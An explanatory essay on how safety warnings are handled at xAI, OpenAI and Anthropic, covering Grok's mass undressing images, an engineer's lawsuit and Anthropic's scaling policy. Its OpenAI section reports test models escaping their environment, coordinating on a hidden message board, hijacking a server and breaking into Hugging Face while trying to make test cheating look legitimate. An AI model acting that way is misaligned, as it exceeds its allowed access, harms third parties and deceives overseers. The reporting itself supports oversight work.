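In October the advocacy group Common Sense Media published tests of ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version for younger users. The group called it an unacceptable risk and said it had failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that some of the promised guardrails did not work. The tests covered what happens once ChatGPT has put someone in the teen version, whereas the 12 percent figure covers minors who are never put in it. To keep erotica away from minors, OpenAI would need both the age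 check and the teen version to work.

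## xAI and Grok

Elon Musk, who also controls the social network X, founded xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, in 2023. Its rival OpenAI took more than five months to shelve ChatGPT's adult mode. xAI had already released a flirtatious chatbot by the summer of 2025, and that December it gave everyone on X a tool that would "undress" real people in photographs. Former employees say company policy follows Musk's wishes. One told The Verge, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants," according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

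The fullest account is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by the Washington Post reporters Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. They obtained internal documents and interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of whom withheld their names for fear of retribution. Musk and xAI did not answer the reporters' questions. When CNN asked for comment on the same events, xAI sent its automatic press reply, "Legacy Media Lies." Musk's side therefore comes mostly from his posts on X.

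### The push for users

Musk left his government post in May 2025 and became a constant presence at xAI, sometimes sleeping at the office. Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's list of free apps. Musk repeatedly promoted a new measure in meetings called "user active seconds", the time people spent conversing with Grok. This measure gives more weight to an hour of compulsive chatting than to a quick, correct answer, and it doesn't account for harm to users.

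Within weeks xAI released Ani, a companion chatbot drawn as an anime character in a short black dress. xAI instructed it to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's undivided adoration. Other companions were instructed to add a question or a story if the conversation stalled. A few months later, OpenAI's advisers objected to adult mode because they feared this kind of emotional dependence.

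xAI also changed its rules for the people who train Grok. It had originally told several teams to skip sexual material so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. By the summer, a worker on the image generator heard that labeling AI-made nudes was fine. The same worker had often seen requests to undress someone since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. The change had begun before Musk came back full-time, since staff received a waiver about handling sexual and disturbing content weeks before he left the government.

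Musk had a case for loosening the rules. He had long complained that competitors' chatbots were censored, and much of what they refuse to produce is legal. In August 2025 he argued that "spicy mode" had helped earlier technologies such as VHS succeed. Safeguards also have drawbacks. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that a company can scan images for children and make its AI more cautious when it finds one, but that such checks slow the system down, use more computing power and block some harmless requests. These are reasonable arguments for allowing fiction about imaginary adults, but they do not justify altering photographs of real people without their consent.

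### Warnings from X

X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and in writing, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X normally found child abuse images by comparing them with a database of known ones. A picture that Grok had just altered would not be in the database, so this method could miss it. The public also had warning in June 2025, when a post on X about how Grok would undress or edit photos of real women drew more than 27 million views.

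According to Gold's January 2026 report for CNN, *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, the safety teams struggled to work out which team at xAI to tell and had little or no oversight of what Grok posted publicly. Yet one of Gold's sources said staff had consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content with Musk himself. Both accounts may be true. The warnings could have reached Musk, who disliked restrictions and alone had undisputed authority to call a halt, without reaching the engineers who could have built a better filter.

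For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had only two or three people, according to two of the Post's sources, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The team dealt with major harms such as cyberweapons. The figure excludes a small group of senior leaders who shared responsibility for product safety and Grok's behavior. A larger team would not necessarily have changed Musk's mind, since OpenAI's larger teams lost their arguments over GPT-4o and o1. But two or three people could hardly have tested every release and also dealt with warnings from X.

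One of Gold's sources said that Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator at a meeting with staff from several teams in late 2025. Around the same time, in early December, three senior safety staff announced that they were leaving: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on the later stages of training; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behavior. The reporting does not establish why they left. Also in December, xAI built its image editing tools into X.

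### Eleven days of images

In late December, users found that they could tag Grok under someone's photo and ask for changes, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly in reply. A single request could now both create a fake image and spread it. Adult performers may have started the trend by asking for sexualized pictures of themselves, but users soon made the same requests about women who had not consented. Musk joined in by reposting images of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis.

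The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the images Grok produced between December 29 and January 8 and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the main count, and 101 of the sampled images appeared to be sexualized images of children. CCDH then applied those shares to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made:

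- 12,995 of 20,000 is 65 percent, or about 3 million sexualized images.
- 101 of 20,000 is 0.5 percent, or about 23,000 sexualized images of children.

The second estimate rests on only 101 images, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error alone. Classification errors are harder to estimate, since an AI model or a human reviewer can easily misjudge a teenager's age. CCDH also cautioned that it had not examined the original photos or the users' requests, or determined whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The 3 million images therefore include some that adults requested of themselves, and the figure is not a count of victims.

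The New York Times (2026) arrived at a lower figure, partly because it left out men and children. It estimated that at least 1.8 million images, or 41 percent, were sexualized pictures of women. According to *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, the newspaper ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), an AI Forensics study of more than 20,000 images, found that 2 percent showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but this includes 18-year-olds and images that were not sexual.

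The detection company Copyleaks gave by far the lowest estimate. Indicator reported that the company saw roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute in the stream it watched on December 31. At that rate, Grok would have produced more than 1,400 such images a day. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative and tried to count only images made without consent. CCDH's figure works out to 190 sexualized images a minute.

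### Musk's reply and the rise in downloads

On January 3, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Within a week, X limited image generation to paying users. On January 14 it announced that it would stop users from making images that put real people into bikinis or underwear wherever such images are illegal. The Post later found that US users could still make them in the separate Grok app.

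Musk also said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". CCDH counted sexualized images whether or not the person was naked, so his statement does not contradict its count. He suggested that "adversarial hacking" of requests might sometimes produce unexpected results, but many users had publicly asked for what they wanted in plain words. By blaming users, he also avoided explaining why his company had released the tool without stronger checks.

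Meanwhile Grok's audience grew, and a manager who judged it by downloads and time spent would have seen an excellent month. The research firm Sensor Tower reported that average daily downloads between January 1 and 19 were 72 percent higher than in the same part of December. Grok climbed into the top 10 of Apple's free apps, and Musk celebrated its rankings in several countries. The scandal probably brought in some of the new users, but Musk was also promoting a new model, and nobody has separated the two effects.

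### The investigations

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on January 12, 2026. It can fine the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), by October 14 the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content and was still gathering evidence. It had set aside the duties to protect children from pornography after X fixed a gap in its age checks. Ofcom said the gap was not directly related to the reports about Grok. It had not issued a provisional finding against X.

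The European Commission announced its own case two weeks after Ofcom, in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The case was still undecided on December 3, when Vergnolle (2026) reported in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of the three annual risk reports X had given regulators mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One of the reports rated the spread of child abuse images on X a "low risk item".

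Vergnolle, a researcher who has studied the companies' legal and technical ties, argues that Grok is part of X's service or closely related to it and should have been covered in the reports. On her account, X had a formal channel through which its safety teams' warnings could have reached a regulator months before the scandal. But X decided what the reports covered, and a review cannot identify dangers in a product the company leaves out.

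California's attorney general and authorities in India and Malaysia also opened investigations. In March 2026 the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) filed a class action on behalf of people in the United States whose childhood photos Grok had allegedly sexualized. The firm estimates that there are thousands of them. The EU has since banned AI systems made to create such images, and those that companies sell without reasonable measures to prevent them. Companies had until December 2 to comply, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*.

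### Devin Kim's lawsuit

On June 9, 2026, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in Santa Clara County, California. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns. Kim had joined in 2024 and later led work on research tools for Grok. He says he repeatedly warned that Grok could encourage discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. In July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts, and Kim says he then worked on re-evaluating its political bias.

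Most of the allegations concern Kim's supervisor, Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder. According to TechCrunch's *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (2026), the complaint alleges that Musk directed xAI to follow the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored him. It also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented the model Grok Code 1 to avoid testing that EU law required, and that Musk "ultimately had to intervene". Ba allegedly said he would rather release an unsafe model than a poor one, and once told Kim, "AI will kill us all anyway".

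Kim was due to present his safety findings to the company's leaders in the week of September 15. He says Ba called him to a meeting beforehand and told him they should part ways, but gave no satisfactory explanation. Kim also says he lost equity as a result, according to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a post by the employment law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw. If his account is true, this is a clear case of retaliation. California law protects employees who report suspected violations to their own employer.

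xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to reporters, and TechCrunch also asked Ba for comment. By early December 2026, news outlets had reported neither a ruling nor a later answer from any of them. The dismissal could have had an ordinary cause, such as a dispute over Kim's work, which only the companies' evidence would show. Kim also has interests of his own. He is seeking damages, he filed three days before SpaceX's planned stock market debut, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks, had named him its president the week before.

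### What a lieutenant hears

Kim's complaint seems to conflict with the former employees' accounts, in which Musk himself regarded safety measures as censorship. But the two may concern different dangers, since Musk could have wanted Grok tested for help with weapons while disliking limits on sexual and political content. Kim's lawyers also had a reason to present Kim as carrying out Musk's instructions, because that makes an engineer look less like a troublemaker.

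Suppose Musk did hold both views. His lieutenants repeatedly heard about usage in meetings and saw him object to restrictions, both in person and in public. They could expect him to notice a late or disappointing model within days, but he might not learn of a skipped test unless something went wrong. A lieutenant who wanted to please him could reasonably guess that speed mattered more, whatever Musk had said about testing. Musk could then sincerely believe he had demanded safety even though employees two levels down saw no sign of that demand.

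Ba may not have been guessing. According to the complaint, he wanted xAI to be the first company to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. That goal could lead him to cut testing under any boss. Either way, Musk needed to hear about problems from someone other than Ba. He apparently did with Grok Code 1, and Kim's presentation might have given the company's leaders another chance to hear about them. Rickover's pink carbon copies had served that purpose in the nuclear Navy.

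### Safety jobs and the move to SpaceX

After the image scandal, xAI began recruiting more people for its safety team, advertising several safety jobs and one for a manager to handle requests from law enforcement. One safety job was to build models to detect and deal with abuse, spam and threats to children. Better filters would address a real weakness, but the duties the Post quoted from the advertisement for that job did not include deciding whether a product was ready for release. The advertisements also do not show how many people xAI hired.

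SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026. By then half of xAI's founders had left or were leaving, and Ba also left that year. Musk said some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". Former employees told The Verge that many people had become disillusioned with the sexual content, the lack of safety standards, and xAI's failure to overtake its competitors.

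Little is public about whom Grok's safety staff have reported to since the purchase. Sharing a parent company could make it easier for X's teams to find the right person at xAI, if SpaceX names someone to receive their warnings and lets that person delay a release. SpaceX's own safety record is disputed. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) recounts a 2023 Reuters report that documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries among SpaceX workers. Some employees blamed a lax culture and Musk's urgency about leaving Earth. SpaceX has defended its record and says it trains its workers extensively in safety.

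## OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

X's safety teams struggled to work out whom to warn at xAI. Warnings also failed to reach the right people at OpenAI in 2026, although everyone involved worked for the same company. That July, models that OpenAI was testing internally left their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No employee had told them to do this. Staff had seen signs of trouble as early as late May, but OpenAI kept training and testing the models.

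OpenAI supplied most of the evidence itself on August 26, in a technical report and a post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Earlier that week, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### What employees saw, and when

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published:

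| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an AI agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has not said whom the team told |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a test of the models' hacking skills | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
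| July 4–7 | Heavy activity by the agents crashed an internal server, and responders found signs that someone had taken control of it | They rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in at Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data were affected |
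| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI's investigators to evidence that its own models were responsible | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | | OpenAI told the public |
| August 26 | | OpenAI published its report |

The break-in came more than six weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after the June alert. OpenAI then took about another week to discover what its models had done, as Forlini pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

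In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the July 19 alert, but Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days earlier, and Hugging Face's evidence helped OpenAI connect the two. The statement did not mention the signs from May and June, perhaps because OpenAI's investigators had not yet pieced them together.

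AI executives outside OpenAI soon demanded more details. On July 23, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions and said the investigation was continuing, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Multiple people inside OpenAI told The Information that the episode had shocked and unsettled the company.

### Overruled, or never told?

Two failures could have gone unrecorded here. Someone may have asked managers to stop the models and been overruled, as the engineers who wanted pictures of *Columbia* were. Or someone may have seen the problem without the news reaching a manager who could act on it. The first failure calls for a way to appeal, and the second for making sure employees know whom to tell when they notice something strange.

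The published evidence mostly suggests that a warning never reached the leaders who needed it. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents was important, so they had to decide what had gone wrong without that information. Yet one team had seen the board in late May, and the June 27 responders had also traced the suspicious activity to it.

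Without it, the security team treated the incident as a server fault. The team blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the machine, which incidentally erased the message board. The blogger thezvi, in *What Happened*, objects that OpenAI then kept training the same models that had learned to use the board. The models had set up a new one by July 8, a day after the tests resumed. A leader who knew the whole history would have had good reason to suspect the models as well as the server.

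The June 27 decision was a different kind of failure, because a warning did reach people whose advice counted. They investigated it and judged that the test could continue. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that a senior manager pressed them to say so. They may have found the activity easy to excuse because signs of hacking were to be expected in a test of hacking. The same alert from an ordinary office network would probably have looked like an attack.

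OpenAI partly explains the confusion by saying that such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer might see a network problem and leave the models' conduct to the researchers, who might see a common case of a model cheating on a test and leave the network to security.

No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI asked to stop the tests and was refused. This is limited reassurance, because the account comes from OpenAI, and an overruled objection would embarrass the company more than a lost message. The documents that the attorneys general want preserved could still reveal such an objection. For now, the best-supported reading is that one team's observation never reached the right leaders and that on-call staff misjudged a later alert.

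OpenAI conceded part of this in two documents published on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post, it changed "could" to "should" and said that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. The post is more candid because "could have" leaves open whether the staff had acted reasonably.

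### The pause and the delay of Astra

OpenAI reacted strongly once it understood what had happened. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The company moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. On August 26 its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

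According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. In 2024, Murati had told safety teams that the launch date of GPT-4o could not move. This time OpenAI delayed its next major model, Astra, and accepted what it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) as great cost and delays to its research.

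The break-in was only one reason. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in it, but on August 7 the company determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed it to pausing development. That day, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the delay and quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had volunteered the information. OpenAI later told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but also said the incident had made them more urgent.

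It is therefore hard to say how much OpenAI would have slowed down if only one of these things had happened. The written threshold probably helped. OpenAI had promised to wait if a model was very capable at hacking, and it made that promise before it knew which model would be affected, so nobody there had to persuade a reluctant executive that this was a reason to wait. The promise is still weaker than a law, since the company can rewrite it.

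Helen Toner, who lost her seat on OpenAI's board in the 2023 crisis, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that a fixed delay matters less than labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI has since released Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said the company had held back certain larger training runs for future versions beyond the original two weeks.

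### Who can stop a run now

OpenAI now has software that reads the models' written reasoning and checks their actions, and the most serious alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. The most important change for dissent is that OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, the responders could let the test run because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have had to show that it was safe to continue.

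This reverses the burden of proof that the Thiokol engineers could not meet before the *Challenger* launch. It also gives on-call staff who receive a page the authority to end the experiment themselves. OpenAI is working on a system that would shut down a test if nobody answers the page, and it has promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring an activity increases the computing power required by roughly 20 percent. That gives teams under deadline a reason to ask for exceptions, and OpenAI would need to make those exceptions hard to get.

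OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but its researchers had tuned the monitors with hindsight to catch this sort of behavior, and the next incident may look different. The company also had an alert two weeks before the break-in, and people decided to carry on, so the 30-minute rule may prove more useful than the software.

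It is less clear what an employee can do when no alarm has gone off. The first known sighting came from a team of people rather than an alert. OpenAI says its new procedures will cover problems that employees notice, and that set severity levels will determine who must respond. It has not described anything like NASA's formal dissent process for someone who still disagrees after the responders decide.

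### Six days on the premises

On July 29, OpenAI also agreed to an outside investigation by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI first offered the researchers two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

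OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 unredacted logs of what the agents had done and reasoned, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from their report. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of the inquiry and state whether the removals affected their conclusions. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important apart from what they noted in the text, such as some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

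The access led to corrections to OpenAI's earlier account. In July, OpenAI had said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce passing answers and were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI also described this motive in its August post.

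But the researchers could not see everything:

- They could not run the main model. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.
- They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for the data they wanted.
- The logs were far too long for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, and inspected only a small number of excerpts themselves. They warned that it made mistakes, and that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

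The agreed questions were a bigger limitation for anyone interested in OpenAI as an organization. All seven concerned the models and the test. The agreement covered June 26 to July 13, which excluded the May sighting. The June 27 alert was within that period, but none of the questions covered why the staff had let the test continue. The researchers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned repairs, and they did not see its report before publication.

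OpenAI could fairly reply that three people cannot examine a whole company in six days, and that few companies would have shown outsiders so much while their own investigators were still at work. METR thanked OpenAI and called the exercise an excellent precedent. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also called for independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with access to run the models involved and analyze their training data. Even those terms would mostly help explain the models. To learn why a warning stalled, investigators would also need staff messages and the freedom to interview the people who had been on call.

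### Robinson's resignation

Several senior people responsible for safety had left OpenAI by mid-August. Axios listed Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Joshua Achiam, who had led work on the company's mission; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. Axios did not report that they left because of the break-in.

David Robinson did connect his departure to how the company works. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches. On October 3 he announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic, writing that the company's "culture is broken". He argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader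 who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted the rigor people expect of nuclear plants.

Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He called this trial and error and said it "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he cited the Hugging Face break-in.

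The example supports him in one respect, because Hugging Face was harmed by a test it did not know about. It was not trying out a new OpenAI product, so companies' usual defense of early release, that users reveal faults while the stakes are still low, does not apply. The break-in also shows a gap in the kind of work Robinson did, because a safety report written for a launch comes too late to prevent harm from a model that is still in the laboratory.

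The evidence for a broken culture, rather than missing rules, is more mixed. Nobody seems to have been clearly responsible for connecting the May sighting with the June alert, and a new procedure can fix that. But the staff who let the test continue on June 27 could already have recommended stopping it. If they had come to assume that a run should continue unless someone proves it dangerous, that would be a cultural problem. OpenAI has not published enough about their reasoning to show whether they had.

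Robinson left at a tense time for OpenAI's safety staff. The company had reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, though no report has linked their dismissal to his resignation. A week after the essay, he repeated his criticism of the culture in an NPR interview with Scott Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

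OpenAI responded to the essay by saying it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. The pause and the new monitoring support that claim, but the response did not address Robinson's complaint about the pace of launches.

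## Anthropic: dissent under a leader who warns of the danger

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares the critics' worry. He has warned publicly about the dangers of AI and has asked the whole industry to slow down. He and his co-founders left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, and they have long presented it as the more careful of the two companies. Safety objections should fare better there than under Musk, and in some ways they do. Senior researchers have written publicly that Anthropic has no plan for controlling the most powerful future systems, and they have kept their jobs. But a leader who already agrees about the danger can also accept a warning without changing course.

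### The case for staying in the race

Anthropic argues that if the most careful company stops, the others will continue and the least careful will set the pace. The company that stopped would also no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, warns that pausing alone "could result in a world that is less safe". Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

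The argument may be right. Jan Leike could continue his safety research after leaving OpenAI partly because Anthropic existed and had strong models to study. But the argument depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose the other companies would create a 10 percent chance of catastrophe on their own. If Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point, and its research and example remove 3, the total falls to 8 percent and the company should keep building models. If its presence also makes rivals hurry, and that adds 4 points, the total rises to 12 percent and it should stop. Researchers who agree about how dangerous each model is can still disagree about how much risk Anthropic adds by making its rivals hurry.

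The engineers who worried about *Challenger* and *Columbia* had to convince managers that a danger existed. Anthropic's managers already believe that a future model could kill people, so when a researcher warns them of this, they can reply that the danger is why someone careful should build it first. The researcher then has to show that a particular safeguard has failed or that the race itself is a mistake, and few employees know enough about rivals' plans to show the second. Any company that considers itself more responsible than its competitors can give the same reply, as OpenAI could about xAI.

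At Anthropic, the chief executive himself partly fills the role of the official dissenters in Hirschman's account of the Johnson White House.

### How the policy changed

Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023. Until 2026 it promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other companies do not.

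The current policy commits Anthropic, in two situations, to delaying a model that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it must wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race against even one careless rival, which is the situation critics fear most. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases.

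Anthropic could fairly say that an honest, limited promise is better than a grand one it would break under pressure. The policy also requires more disclosure than before. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and admit when its models pose significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk from competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, must approve the report too.

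Smaller changes have also loosened the rules. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of safety evaluations three days late. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. In July 2026 it stopped promising fully unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead, because some of the information was too sensitive to share widely. Both reasons are sensible, and Anthropic announced both changes. Still, a company can rewrite its own commitments when they become inconvenient, so they give a dissenter less to rely on than the law that protects the head of the Navy's reactor program.

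### The reporting channel

Anthropic lists three routes for employees with safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected violations of the scaling policy. The anonymous channel has the most formal rules:

1. An employee reports a suspected violation, by name or anonymously. The possible recipients include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer.
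2. Anthropic must investigate promptly and record what it finds.
3. The board receives a quarterly update on the reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate.
4. If Anthropic confirms a violation that poses a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board. It may also tell the public.

Anthropic's scaling policy requires at least one recipient of a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer to be a director, but it has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive. In the policy, Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation and bars non-disparagement terms that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In February 2026 it added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation, and it published the updated rules in March.

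X's safety teams had nothing this clear and struggled to find out whom to warn at xAI. But Anthropic's channel covers only violations of its scaling policy. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that the channel is not a complete whistleblowing policy, and that Anthropic deals with other misconduct under policies it had not published.

The February rewrite also reduced what an employee can report. Before it, someone who believed that Anthropic was training a model without adequate safeguards could report a broken promise. Now the same person might find that the company had followed every step by writing a risk report, collecting comments, and letting the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide to continue. A NASA engineer can file a formal dissent against a decision that broke no rule. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the internal feedback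 on each risk report, which goes to the board and the Trust with the report, but the policy does not require anyone to answer an objection raised there.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, is one of Anthropic's co-founders. He approves decisions about models, interprets the policy and can receive reports of violations. The *Columbia* investigators wanted people in such positions to have no stake in the project they judged, and a founder presumably has a very large one. But a founder can probably contradict Amodei more easily than a hired safety manager could.

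### The Trust and the founders' vote

Anthropic filed to go public confidentially in June 2026 and publicly in October. That month, Fortune described who would control the company in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share held through their holding company. They have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

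Anthropic must regularly brief the Trust on its models and their risks, so on paper the Trust is better informed than the OpenAI directors who learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to order an outside review of any risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. These powers let it challenge a single decision without dismissing anyone. If it wanted a new chief executive, its directors could face a staff revolt like the one OpenAI's directors faced in 2023.

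The founders' vote protects them from shareholders who want Anthropic to move faster and equally from those who want more caution. Investors' doubts helped stop ChatGPT's adult mode, but Anthropic's public shareholders could do little except sell their shares.

### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who researched how to train AI models, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not really taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

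In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what would come later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Because he was not reporting a broken rule, the reporting channel would have had nothing to investigate. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he may not have seen much of how it made decisions. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, which makes a financial motive less likely, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

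Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people. Fortune (2026) compared this with 6.1 million views for Leike's 2024 post about OpenAI and roughly 1 million in two days for a post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma explained that he had only wanted to say goodbye before a period of quiet. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Coxon's warning almost immediately and promised a bill to pause AI development, as Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Skeptics suspect that such warnings help AI companies by making their products seem all-powerful, but Coxon insisted that his was not a "marketing stunt".

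Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with part of what Coxon had written. Hubinger confirmed that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He stayed at the company, however, and according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), he considered current models low-risk, which makes it easier to see how someone with that estimate could keep working there.

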